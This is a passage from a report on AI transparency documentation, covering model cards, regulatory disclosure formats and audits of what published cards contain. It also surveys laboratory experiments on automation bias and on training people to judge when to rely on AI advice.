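AWS's *Rekognition face matching* comes closer to a usable statement than Microsoft's warning about age. It gives the date of the release it covers (30 October 2024), the threshold (95 out of 100) and the outside laboratory that ran the test. It also reports that the service correctly matched 99.97185% of genuine pairs in the group with the worst result, out of six defined by skin tone and gender. That is about 28 wrongful rejections per 100,000 genuine pairs. The card omits how many pairs the laboratory used and which group had the worst result.

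The test conditions are a bigger problem. The photos were well lit, with no blur and nothing covering the face. AWS expects error rates to differ between a phone that takes clear selfies and a doorway camera whose images are darker and blurrier. It gives no figure for the doorway camera, so a building manager has only the impressive figure from clear, well-lit photos.

Both companies' cards cover one service each. A system card describes a larger whole, and Microsoft now publishes system cards called "application cards" and "platform cards". The platform card for Microsoft Discovery, on which AI agents help with scientific research, covers intended users, capabilities, intended uses, the models inside, performance, limitations, prohibited uses and evaluations. Several limitations come with advice. Microsoft lists automation bias among them and advises against any use that leaves no room for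 meaningful human review at key decision points. It also warns that answers can gradually get worse in very long conversations and suggests starting a new one, but this advice doesn't specify how long is too long or how much worse the answers get.

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their major models. The cards focus on dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse and the model's conduct in tests, because customers may use the same model for thousands of unrelated purposes. An agency that built a child-protection tool on such a model could learn from the card how well the model resists harmful requests, but it would have to do its own testing to find the tool's error rate for families that had recently moved.

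### Formats for deployers, clinicians and the public

Governments and hospitals have produced five formats for readers outside the technology industry, two of them specific to health care. Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed the "Model Facts" label, a short summary of a clinical prediction tool, in 2020. The US health IT rule HTI-1 introduced a list of "source attributes" for predictive tools in medical records software. The other three formats are the instructions for use under Article 13(3) of the EU AI Act, the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

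| Format | Who writes it | Main readers | Where limitations appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU instructions for use | The provider of a high-risk system | The deploying organisation | Accuracy and what affects it; foreseeable risks; results for specific groups |
| Model Facts label | The team responsible for the clinical tool | Clinicians | Validation and performance; uses and directions; warnings |
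| HTI-1 source attributes | The developer of certified health software | Hospitals and their clinicians | Out-of-scope uses; validation; performance measures |
| UK transparency record | The public body that uses the tool | The public | Technical specification; risks and mitigations |
| Canadian impact assessment | The federal department planning the system | The department, then the public | Answers on data, possible effects and safeguards |

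Article 13(3) has the most detailed legal list. As set out by the European Commission, the instructions must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the metrics used, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them
- circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse
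- where applicable, technical features that help to explain the output, and information for interpreting it
- when appropriate, performance for specific persons or groups, and details of the input, training and test data
- changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of the initial assessment
- human oversight measures
- computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance, including software updates
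- where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs

This list covers a good part of a usable limitation statement. But the provider must report results for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the list has no item for sample sizes, the date of a test or the version tested. It also doesn't require the provider to connect the items. A provider could give one overall accuracy figure and elsewhere name "incomplete family records" as a circumstance that may reduce it, without telling the agency by how much. The instructions must also be "concise" and "complete", and a provider worried about liability has good reason to favour completeness.

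The Model Facts label is meant for the person making the decision. It gives the tool's performance results, directions for use, and warnings about when not to rely on the tool. A short label is an advantage on a hospital ward, but a single page can cover only a few patient groups.

HTI-1 serves the hospital as well as the clinician. ONC (2024), the US health department's office for health IT, created the disclosure requirement when it revised the rules for certifying medical records software. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, the aim was to give clinical users a consistent, baseline set of information for judging whether an algorithm is fair, valid, effective and safe. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals. The online guide *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* lists 31 attributes for predictive tools.

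The same office, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove these "model card" requirements entirely. It published the proposal in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. Developers still had to supply the attributes in January 2026, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advised them to keep what they had built until the rule became final.

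The reason for the proposal is relevant to every format here. Reed Smith's law firm commentary, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Winecoff and Bogen's review is consistent with the concern about utility, but clinical utility is only one way to judge such a list of attributes. For example, a hospital could use the attributes to reject a poor tool, so its doctors would never encounter the tool's errors.

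The UK and Canadian formats describe the tool in the context of the decision. A UK record begins with a short description in plain language. A more detailed part covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, what human review and staff training there is, and how people can appeal. A family contesting a decision would find this more useful than a model card, since they can learn from it whom to ask and what a human was supposed to check.

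Canada's assessment is a questionnaire whose score determines a system's impact level, which in turn determines the safeguards required. It measures the stakes of a decision and the precautions around it, but does not give an error rate. Two systems could receive the same level even if one makes three times as many errors as the other.

### One document or several

Separate documents let each author write about what they know. A dataset's creators can describe how they collected it, but they cannot foresee every model that others will train on it. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), a proposal designed around EU rules, follows this logic and moves the description of the data from the model card to its own card. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a similar structure for the company's internal rules, with separate layers for models, platform services and applications.

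Readers must follow the links and combine what they find, and they can easily miss something, as the advice about children and the Face API shows. Arnold and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each supplier documents its own component and the company that assembles the service includes those sheets in a complete one. That company still has to test the combination, because a fault may arise only when the parts work together.

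Even a complete document from the supplier needs adapting for caseworkers, because the supplier may know the error rate for families with short records without knowing that caseworkers can see a family's previous address on the second screen of the file. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes such a step in the company's rules for deploying other suppliers' applications. Staff examine the developer's documentation, record the intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an internal registry, and inform users about the limitations. A child-protection agency could do the same and produce two sentences for caseworkers and a much longer file for managers and auditors.

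### Standard or tailored

Standard fields help purchasers compare products, but the two face-matching services report their accuracy without them. AWS reports a worst-group true non-match rate of 99.99988% at a threshold of 95 out of 100, or about 1.2 false matches per million pairs of different people. Microsoft expects 1 false positive in 1,000,000 at a threshold of 0.6 out of 1. A purchaser cannot tell from these similar figures which service is better, because AWS's is the worst result among six groups in a laboratory test on high-quality photos, while Microsoft's is a theoretical rate based on an unnamed dataset.

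Arnold and colleagues would not let the supplier choose the metrics and test conditions, because it may pick those that make the product look good. Gebru and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that no single form fits every organisation, and that teams will probably write datasheets only if the task fits into their existing work. The information worth reporting also differs by field. The native language of the people who labelled a dataset may matter a great deal for recorded speech but would hardly matter for X-rays.

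The two positions are compatible if the standard covers only measurement. It could require every supplier of risk scores to report the same four error rates, with totals, for the same basic groups. Someone who knows the work would still have to write the condition and the recommended action, because "check the previous county's records" makes sense only in an agency that can request them.

Researchers also disagree about whether software should fill in these documents. Gebru and colleagues do not want datasheets automated, since creators benefit mainly from reflecting on the questions. Arnold and colleagues expect software to fill in most of a FactSheet while developers build the service, because doing it by hand is laborious. Software is well suited to copying test results and version numbers, but less suited to identifying which uses would be a mistake, a question that might lead a developer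 to stop and reconsider.

### Static or interactive

A printed page usually reports errors at one threshold, but the agency may choose another. If it investigates families with scores of 7 and above instead of 8 and above, it will miss fewer children in danger but investigate more safe families. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that digital model cards include a slider so that readers can see how performance changes with the threshold. This would help the manager who sets the policy, but not a caseworker who has ten minutes for a family.

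A warning that appears on the screen only when the case meets the condition would be a better kind of interactivity for the caseworker. The software could compare the date of the family's last move with the current date and display the two sentences next to the score. The caseworker would then not have to remember the warning or recognise the case. EU law leaves room for such a design, since Article 13(2) allows instructions "in an appropriate digital format or otherwise". However, the design works only for conditions that the system's records contain, so the warning would not appear if the agency had no record of the family's move.

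### Keeping the reader up to date

A warning can become false when the supplier improves the system. Mitchell and colleagues show this with a model card for TOXICITY, a model that scores how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". By version 5, the developers had made its performance much more even across such terms. A moderator who still relied on the version 1 results would distrust scores that had become more reliable.

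The same could happen in the earlier example of the agency with 1,000 cases. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy in the weak group of 200 cases from 70% to 90%, while the experts' accuracy stays at 80%. Before the update, experts who followed the warning and overrode every score in that group got 160 cases right, 20 more than the AI would have. If they keep following the warning after the update, they still get 160 right, but the AI would now get 180.

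Documentation can account for system updates in several ways. AWS ties each card to a release. For example, *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*, its card for a service that reads identity documents, applies to the release current as of 7 November 2022. AWS also advises face-matching customers to consider retesting periodically, because a change in the service can change its outputs. The datasheet questions cover how the creators will tell users about updates, for example by mailing list, and what will happen to older versions. Arnold and colleagues propose a new FactSheet for every change to a service. Under their proposal, suppliers could add test results to an existing sheet but never remove any.

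Keeping the old sheets matters for appeals, because the current sheet may no longer mention a fault in an earlier version. A family challenging a decision from last spring needs to know what the supplier had disclosed about the version in use then.

All these arrangements depend on somebody at the agency noticing the new document and passing it on. The person who signed up for a mailing list may have worked in procurement and since left. The agency could reduce this risk by storing each warning in the software with the version number it applies to. When the supplier installed a new version, the software would withdraw the old warning and alert a named manager. The manager would have to confirm or replace the warning before caseworkers saw any more scores for the group it covers.

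## What audits of published documents find

Templates such as the model card have sections for test results and limitations, but developers usually don't have to fill them in. Researchers have therefore collected many published documents and counted what they contain. Most of these audits cover Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish an AI model for others to download and build on. Developers can post a model card on each model's page.

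An audit of published documents can show whether developers wrote anything about a system's weaknesses, but not whether anyone read it or made a better decision because of it.

### Hugging Face in 2022

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

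| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but far fewer described how well it worked or where it failed. The researchers used software to sort sentences by topic and found test results in only 26.9% of the Evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. These results tended to be averages over a whole test set, so they rarely showed how a model performed for a particular group of people. Of the Limitations sections, 30.1% discussed weaknesses in the data and 27.2% discussed weaknesses in the model. Disclaimers were also common, for example that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool.

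The imbalance was growing. The share of cards with a Training section rose by about 0.2% a week, while the shares with Limitations and Evaluation sections fell. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so the shares may have fallen because many new developers wrote short cards, not because established developers became less careful.

### Fuller cards and downloads

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. For comparison, the researchers randomly selected 92 similar models and did not edit their pages.

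The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards appeared. The estimated effect is the change for models with new cards minus the change for the comparison models, which removes any rise or fall that affected both groups.

The team posted the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and a holiday should have reduced downloads of the comparison models too. The experiment covered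 few models and the two batches gave very different results, so it remains uncertain whether fuller cards increase downloads.

Even a reliable increase in downloads would be weak evidence about the effect of limitation statements, because the experiment tested whole cards and could not separate the effect of a warning from that of clearer instructions for running the model. Downloads also measure adoption, and some come from automated scripts. A good limitation statement should sometimes reduce downloads, because some readers will learn from it that they need another model.

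### Newer counts

Cards have become more common since 2022. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that just over 31% of the available models had no card in March 2025, compared with 57% in the earlier audit, though the two studies may not have counted in the same way. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, which are general-purpose models whose internal parameters anyone can download, and found that 498 had a card on 11 January 2026.

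It is less clear whether developers write about limitations more often than they used to. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to copy information into a standard inventory from the pages of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The program found information on technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. An earlier study of 159,000 models, which *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises, found information on bias for 18%.

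The 16.7% is close to the 17.4% from 2022, but this may be a coincidence. Liang and colleagues counted only models with cards, while Erfan and colleagues relied on a program that evidently misses some information. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although many Hugging Face cards contain one. Such a program can also overcount. It found descriptions for 99.99% of the models, but only 211 of those descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

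Audits of popular models give much higher figures. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related terms and found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of their 500 models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 66,909 models, examined a sample of 18 popular cards more closely. A keyword check found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Because the sample is so small, the true share among popular cards could be from about 44% to 84%.

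These higher figures come from the most popular models, and the researchers accepted much more as evidence, so the figures do not show that documentation has improved fourfold since 2022. In the sample of 18, a card could count if it described what the model was for, even if it had no information about where the model fails. In the 500-model study, the most common category of safety terms was information security, which has little to do with whether a score is right.

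Keyword searches are also unreliable because developers use different names for the same things. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for usage information alone. They also graded each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered technical topics such as the model's architecture. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in detail. Whether a topic is detailed or merely mentioned matters more to a reader than whether it has a heading, since "may be biased" would count as a mention of limitations.

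Popular models have longer model cards than obscure ones, but among the most popular, the amount of safety information depends mainly on the company. Wu and colleagues found a median card length of 451 words for the most downloaded tenth of their models, against 230 to 240 for the least downloaded four fifths. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related terms, but they covered only the top 500 models. Meta and Google, for example, used many more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. An agency therefore cannot treat a model's popularity as a sign that its developer has documented the risks.

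### What real cards leave out

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) checked ten model cards against a list of 43 things that a model's documentation should explain. They compiled the list from 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines, three documentation templates, and a sample of existing cards and earlier audits. Five of the ten cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five belonged to models that were trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

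The five praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 items, and the five trending cards covered 11. All ten reported on the quality of the training or testing, and almost all described the intended use. Fewer covered limitations or inappropriate uses. Almost all the praised cards discussed biases and weaknesses in performance but did not assess the risks thoroughly. Their advice on reducing risk was mostly for users to assess the risks themselves or train the model further for their own purpose.

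None of the ten cards explained how a person could oversee the model or override its predictions. This omission is partly reasonable, since a downloaded model has no override button until somebody builds the model into a product. But the company that builds the product then has to write that explanation, and it needs to know where the model fails to write it well. The 43 items are also an ambitious standard, because they combine requirements from many guidelines and no single template includes them all.

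Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see the model card mainly as a marketing tool. Consistent with this, the cards were fullest on capabilities and vaguest on risks. Chae and colleagues describe similar vagueness in the 500 popular cards. Many included warnings that protect the developer more than they help the reader, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without details of how the developer had tested the model, what failures it had shown or under what conditions its safeguards broke down.

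### The largest AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of individual cards. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build products on. The index gives each company up to 100 points, one for each type of information it discloses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 40.7 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

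Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team updated the criteria and made several of them stricter. The set of companies also changed. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, but the new criteria make it hard to tell how much of that drop reflects less disclosure.

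The companies disclosed test results better than training data. Even so, outsiders often could not reproduce the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. This gap affects every accuracy figure in a card, because a model trained on the test questions may do well on the test and much worse on new cases.

A company's score also depends heavily on what the auditors look for. Mamirov and colleagues published another scorecard in the same month, and xAI was among the top scorers, at about 80%. They gave almost half the points for safety tests and critical risks, whereas the index devotes 34 of its 100 items to the data, computing power and other resources behind a model. Three language models did their scoring by majority vote. Neither scorecard measures whether a caseworker could use the documents to recognise when an AI system's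 score is wrong.

A document can also be too detailed for most of its readers. *Model Cards*, from the website Free Systems, condenses AI laboratories' documents into trading cards. It lists the document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, or about two hours of reading. A specialist deciding whether to build on the model may find the time to read it, but few people who later use the product will.

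### Medical devices and other high-stakes products

Stricter rules do not guarantee fuller public documents. In the United States, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI medical devices, and the agency publishes a summary of the evidence behind each decision. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) draws on data from the summaries of 691 devices that the agency cleared between 1995 and July 2023.

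| Information in the public summary | Share of the 691 devices |
|---|---|
| Number of people or cases in the study | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the condition whom the device detects) | 24.0% |
| Results for separate groups, such as men and women | 8.7% |
| Positive predictive value (share of flagged patients who have the condition) | 6.2% |
| Possible risks to health | 6.1% |
| Demographic make-up of the study group | 4.5% |

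The public summary gave the positive predictive value, which a doctor needs to interpret a flag, for only 43 devices. Hospitals also receive a manual with each device. It may contain more than the summary, so these figures may understate what clinicians are told.

Reporting has improved somewhat for later devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024, found that 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the device correctly clears).

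Similar gaps exist outside the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 products that Japan's regulator had approved. For tests of the software on its own, none came with complete information on the patients' age, sex and ethnicity or nationality, and 16 came with only the number of cases. One product for detecting lung nodules had been tested on 232 cases from the United States. Its developer reported separate results for four makes of scanner, with sensitivity between 65% and 69%, but none by age or sex. A Japanese hospital could therefore check whether its scanner was one of the four, but not whether the software works as well on its own patients.

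In some cases, the information is missing because nobody has collected it. A review of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 found that only 3 had been tested on patient outcomes (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). A better template would not help the developers of the other devices report whether patients fared better, because they have no such results.

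Public registers of government systems are hard to audit for missing entries. Anyone can count the entries in the UK's register of algorithmic tools and check which fields are empty, but to work out how many tools are missing, an auditor would need a separate list of every tool that public bodies use.

### Why limitations go unwritten

Many of the gaps in these documents seem to have ordinary causes. Winecoff and Bogen's review found that practitioners often lack the time, resources and incentives to document their work, and that the task fits badly into their daily routine. A developer who spends a week testing a model on older people does all the work, while most of the benefit goes to others. The developer may even lose users to a competitor who skipped the test and so has no bad results to report.

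Liang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which users named the Limitations and Uses sections as the hardest to write. Developers can copy training settings from a file, but to describe where a model could fail its users, they have to imagine how strangers might use it.

Teams may also forget details they need to document. Winecoff and Bogen warn that a team may find it very hard to reconstruct later how people labelled the data or which risks it tried to reduce, so they advise recording this during the work. In larger companies, according to Mamirov and colleagues, engineers, safety teams and communications staff each hold part of the knowledge and often work separately. Mamirov and colleagues offer this as a general explanation and did not interview any such staff.

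Copied text fills some of the gaps. In the 2022 audit, 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact came from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. This worked well enough for carbon emissions, which software can track, but it works less well for limitations, because a new model can fail in ways that the older model it was built on did not. Some developers in that audit warned only that their model might share the older model's biases, which is honest but shows that they had not checked whether it did.

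Companies that adapt an AI model often cannot easily check whether it has inherited weaknesses from an older model, because they do not know enough about the older one. Chae and colleagues note that developers train many open-weight models partly on the output of other models and rarely disclose this in a standard way. A company that adapts such a model for child protection may therefore inherit a weakness that no model card mentions.

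Outside pressure may change what companies write, although unevenly. In 2021, the FDA made recommendations on transparency and on monitoring for bias. Lin and colleagues found that the share of devices with results for separate groups rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards, while the share with results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. The recommendations may have caused the rise, but so may other changes in the industry.

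The transparency index provides similar evidence. When its researchers asked companies to submit their own reports in 2024, every company they had also scored the year before published something new, and companies released new information on 16.6 of the 100 items on average. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

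## Laboratory experiments on training users

An agency can train its staff to look for a system's weaknesses even if the supplier says little about them. A laboratory is the easiest place to test whether such training improves decisions, because researchers there know the right answer to every case and can decide at random who gets the training. Some of the most informative experiments are in process control, where a person supervises machinery that mostly runs itself.

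### Meeting failures in a spacecraft simulator

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students to look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid usually raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid at any time by viewing tank levels, flow rates and recent graphs. They also had two small side tasks that competed for their attention.

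All the students practised finding faults by hand before they used the aid. The researchers then warned them all that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for one group. For the other, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure the students noticed the misses.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and then missed the tenth. In the group that received only a warning, 80% made an omission error, meaning they failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of the exposed group. These percentages probably represent 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

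When the aid missed another fault a little later, the gap between the groups had nearly disappeared (22.2% against 18.2%). Experiencing one real failure during the test apparently had the same effect on the warned group as training had on the other. On the job, a user would have to miss one fault to learn this lesson. A caseworker who closes the file on a child in danger because of a low score may never find out about the mistake, and so may not learn from it.

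The aid detected the last fault but gave a false diagnosis. About 74% of the students made a commission error by ordering the wrong repair, and the rate was almost the same in both groups. Most of those who did had not looked up enough information to catch the mistake, but about a fifth had opened everything they needed to refute the diagnosis and still followed it.

Exposure to missed alarms made students watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing, but did not make them check diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) in which some trainees encountered false diagnoses. These trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that the aid could fail, but they did not watch the system more closely between alarms.

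People seem to learn which function of a system fails and keep trusting the others. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. For the child-protection tool, a course that showed only safe families with high scores might teach caseworkers to question high scores but still accept low ones. The course would also need to show children in danger who received low scores.

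### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on such errors in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. However, training made a large difference in the spacecraft experiments, which Manzey had helped to run.

The experiments are consistent with the review if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students in the exposed group still missed each silent fault and most followed the false diagnosis. They contradict the review, at least for failure exposure, if it means "reduce".

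The review's claim about instructions is better supported. Despite a clear warning shortly before the test, 80% of one group were unprepared for the first missed alarm. The experiment shows that the warning was not enough, but it cannot show whether the warning helped, because every student received it.

A larger experiment gives better evidence on commission errors. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students use a newer version of the simulator and warned all of them to check every diagnosis. The aid gave half the students a false diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all of them one at the end. The final false diagnosis misled 9 of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier one (20.4%), but only 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%).

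The pooled figures combine short and long sessions, which had different results. Before the final failure, half the students in each group saw 5 correct diagnoses and the other half saw 20.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Misled, no earlier failure | Misled, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

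Nearly all the benefit came from the short sessions. There were too few errors to conclude that the protection wore off, but also little sign that it lasted two hours. The results for students' checking are more encouraging. In the long sessions, those who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the relevant information on average, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference persisted even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

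More checking helps only if people take in what they see. Of the 11 students whom the final diagnosis misled, five had opened all the relevant information, but four of those five could not correctly recall it a moment later. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It fits Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation of automation bias, which centers on attention. If an agency makes caseworkers tick a box to confirm that they have read the file, a caseworker might open the file and tick the box without taking in the contents.

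### Teaching users when to rely on the system

Experiencing failures in the simulator taught people to check, but a caseworker with ten minutes per family cannot check everything. Onboarding can instead try to teach users which kinds of cases to leave to the system and which to decide themselves.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to produce such lessons automatically. Their main task was to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The method has four steps:

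1. **Record people's habits.** A first set of 25 people judged photographs alone and then with the AI's help. The researchers recorded when people were right, when the AI was right and when people chose to use its answer.
2. **Find groups of cases where the habits are wrong.** Software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs have similar numbers. It then searches for groups in which one simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would produce fewer errors than people's habits.
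3. **Describe each group in words.** A language model reads 15 examples from inside the group and 5 from outside it, and writes a description. The software looks for an outside case that fits the description well and an inside case that fits it badly, and the language model uses them to write a better version.
4. **Teach the rules.** The user judges an example from the group and learns whether they and the AI were right. The screen then shows the description, the rule, and how accurate people and the AI are in that group. Users repeat the lessons that they got wrong.

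The third step makes vague descriptions more precise. In one example, the group consisted of empty highways at night. The first description did not say that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. A busy city street at night exposed the problem, and the language model eventually added that the highway was clear and uncongested.

The second step depends on a simple measure of what a rule is worth:

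> gain = errors in the group under people's present habits − errors in the group if people follow the rule

Suppose people make 12 errors on a group of 40 photographs under their present habits, and the AI makes 5. The rule "use the AI" then has a gain of 7. If people already used the AI's answer for all 40, the gain would be zero and the software would not create a lesson. Limitation statements are not filtered this way, so their warnings may cover cases in which users already ignore the system. They also rarely identify cases in which users should rely on the system more, and too little reliance was the main problem in the judgements that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

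Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on paid participants from Prolific, a research recruitment website. They also ran the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions, using advice from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model.

| | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
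| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant improvement. Trained users also decided faster (5.9 seconds per photograph versus 7.8) and chose the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time versus 16.5%). They were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone, which would be complementarity, but the researchers tested only the difference between trained and untrained users of the AI.

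It is less clear which part of the lessons worked. Another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by an older method, but saw no descriptions or rules. They reached 80.4%, not significantly better than untrained users. Mozannar and colleagues infer that their lessons did more than familiarise users with the task. But the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice with feedback could account for much of the gain.

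The lessons did not improve accuracy on exam questions. This may be because people scored 20 points below the AI overall, which, by the formula in the theory section, can leave few groups of questions where overriding it helps. Mozannar and colleagues make a similar point about the gap and add that GPT-3.5 often wrote in its explanations that it could not answer. Users who read this already had a warning about that question.

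The on-screen recommendations are relevant to the idea of displaying a warning next to a score. Whenever a case fell into one of the groups, users saw advice on whether to use the AI's answer. When users received these recommendations without lessons, accuracy was 4.2 points higher on traffic lights and 5.2 points lower on exam questions than with no recommendations. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. An agency that wants its software to display warnings should therefore test them first.

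### A document and a practice round compared

In Mozannar and colleagues' experiments, everyone who worked with the AI first saw a Human-AI card, a short document similar to a model card. It gave the average accuracy of the AI and of humans, described the training data, and listed the AI's accuracy for several kinds of case. The experiments therefore measured the effect of teaching people who already had documentation. They cannot show the card's own effect, because no group used the AI without seeing the card.

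Parts of the card were also impossible to use. For traffic lights, it gave the AI's accuracy as 62% when the photograph contained one to four lights and 86% when it contained none. A user who knew which figure applied would already have the answer. The other categories, such as photographs without cars, were easier to recognise.

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared reading about an AI agent with practising alongside it. They recruited 60 university students and staff, most of whom regularly played video games. Each participant flew one aircraft in a surveillance game while an AI agent flew another, and the pair tried to identify targets and weapons without taking too much damage. Before the game, 20 participants read a six-page document based on a model card, 20 played a training round with the agent, and 20 did neither.

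Average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 after the document, 1,295 after the practice round and 1,275 with neither. But people played differently. The document explained that the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, so its readers quickly gave the agent the dangerous work. Many then kept to this safe strategy and missed the bonus for finishing early, which they could earn only by taking some risk themselves. People who had practised with the agent were more willing to let it act on its own.

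Eight of the 20 readers also said that they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read, and most participants found the formulas for the agent's priorities too complex to use during the game. Meanwhile, the group with neither document nor practice began to discover the same division of work by playing. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with practice, but did not test this.

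The agent in this game followed fixed rules and did not give advice that could be right or wrong, so the experiment is more about how people share work with a system than whether they can spot a bad score. But it shows that a document can change behaviour without improving results, so an agency should not take a change in how staff use a tool as proof that its course worked.

### Short lessons that backfire

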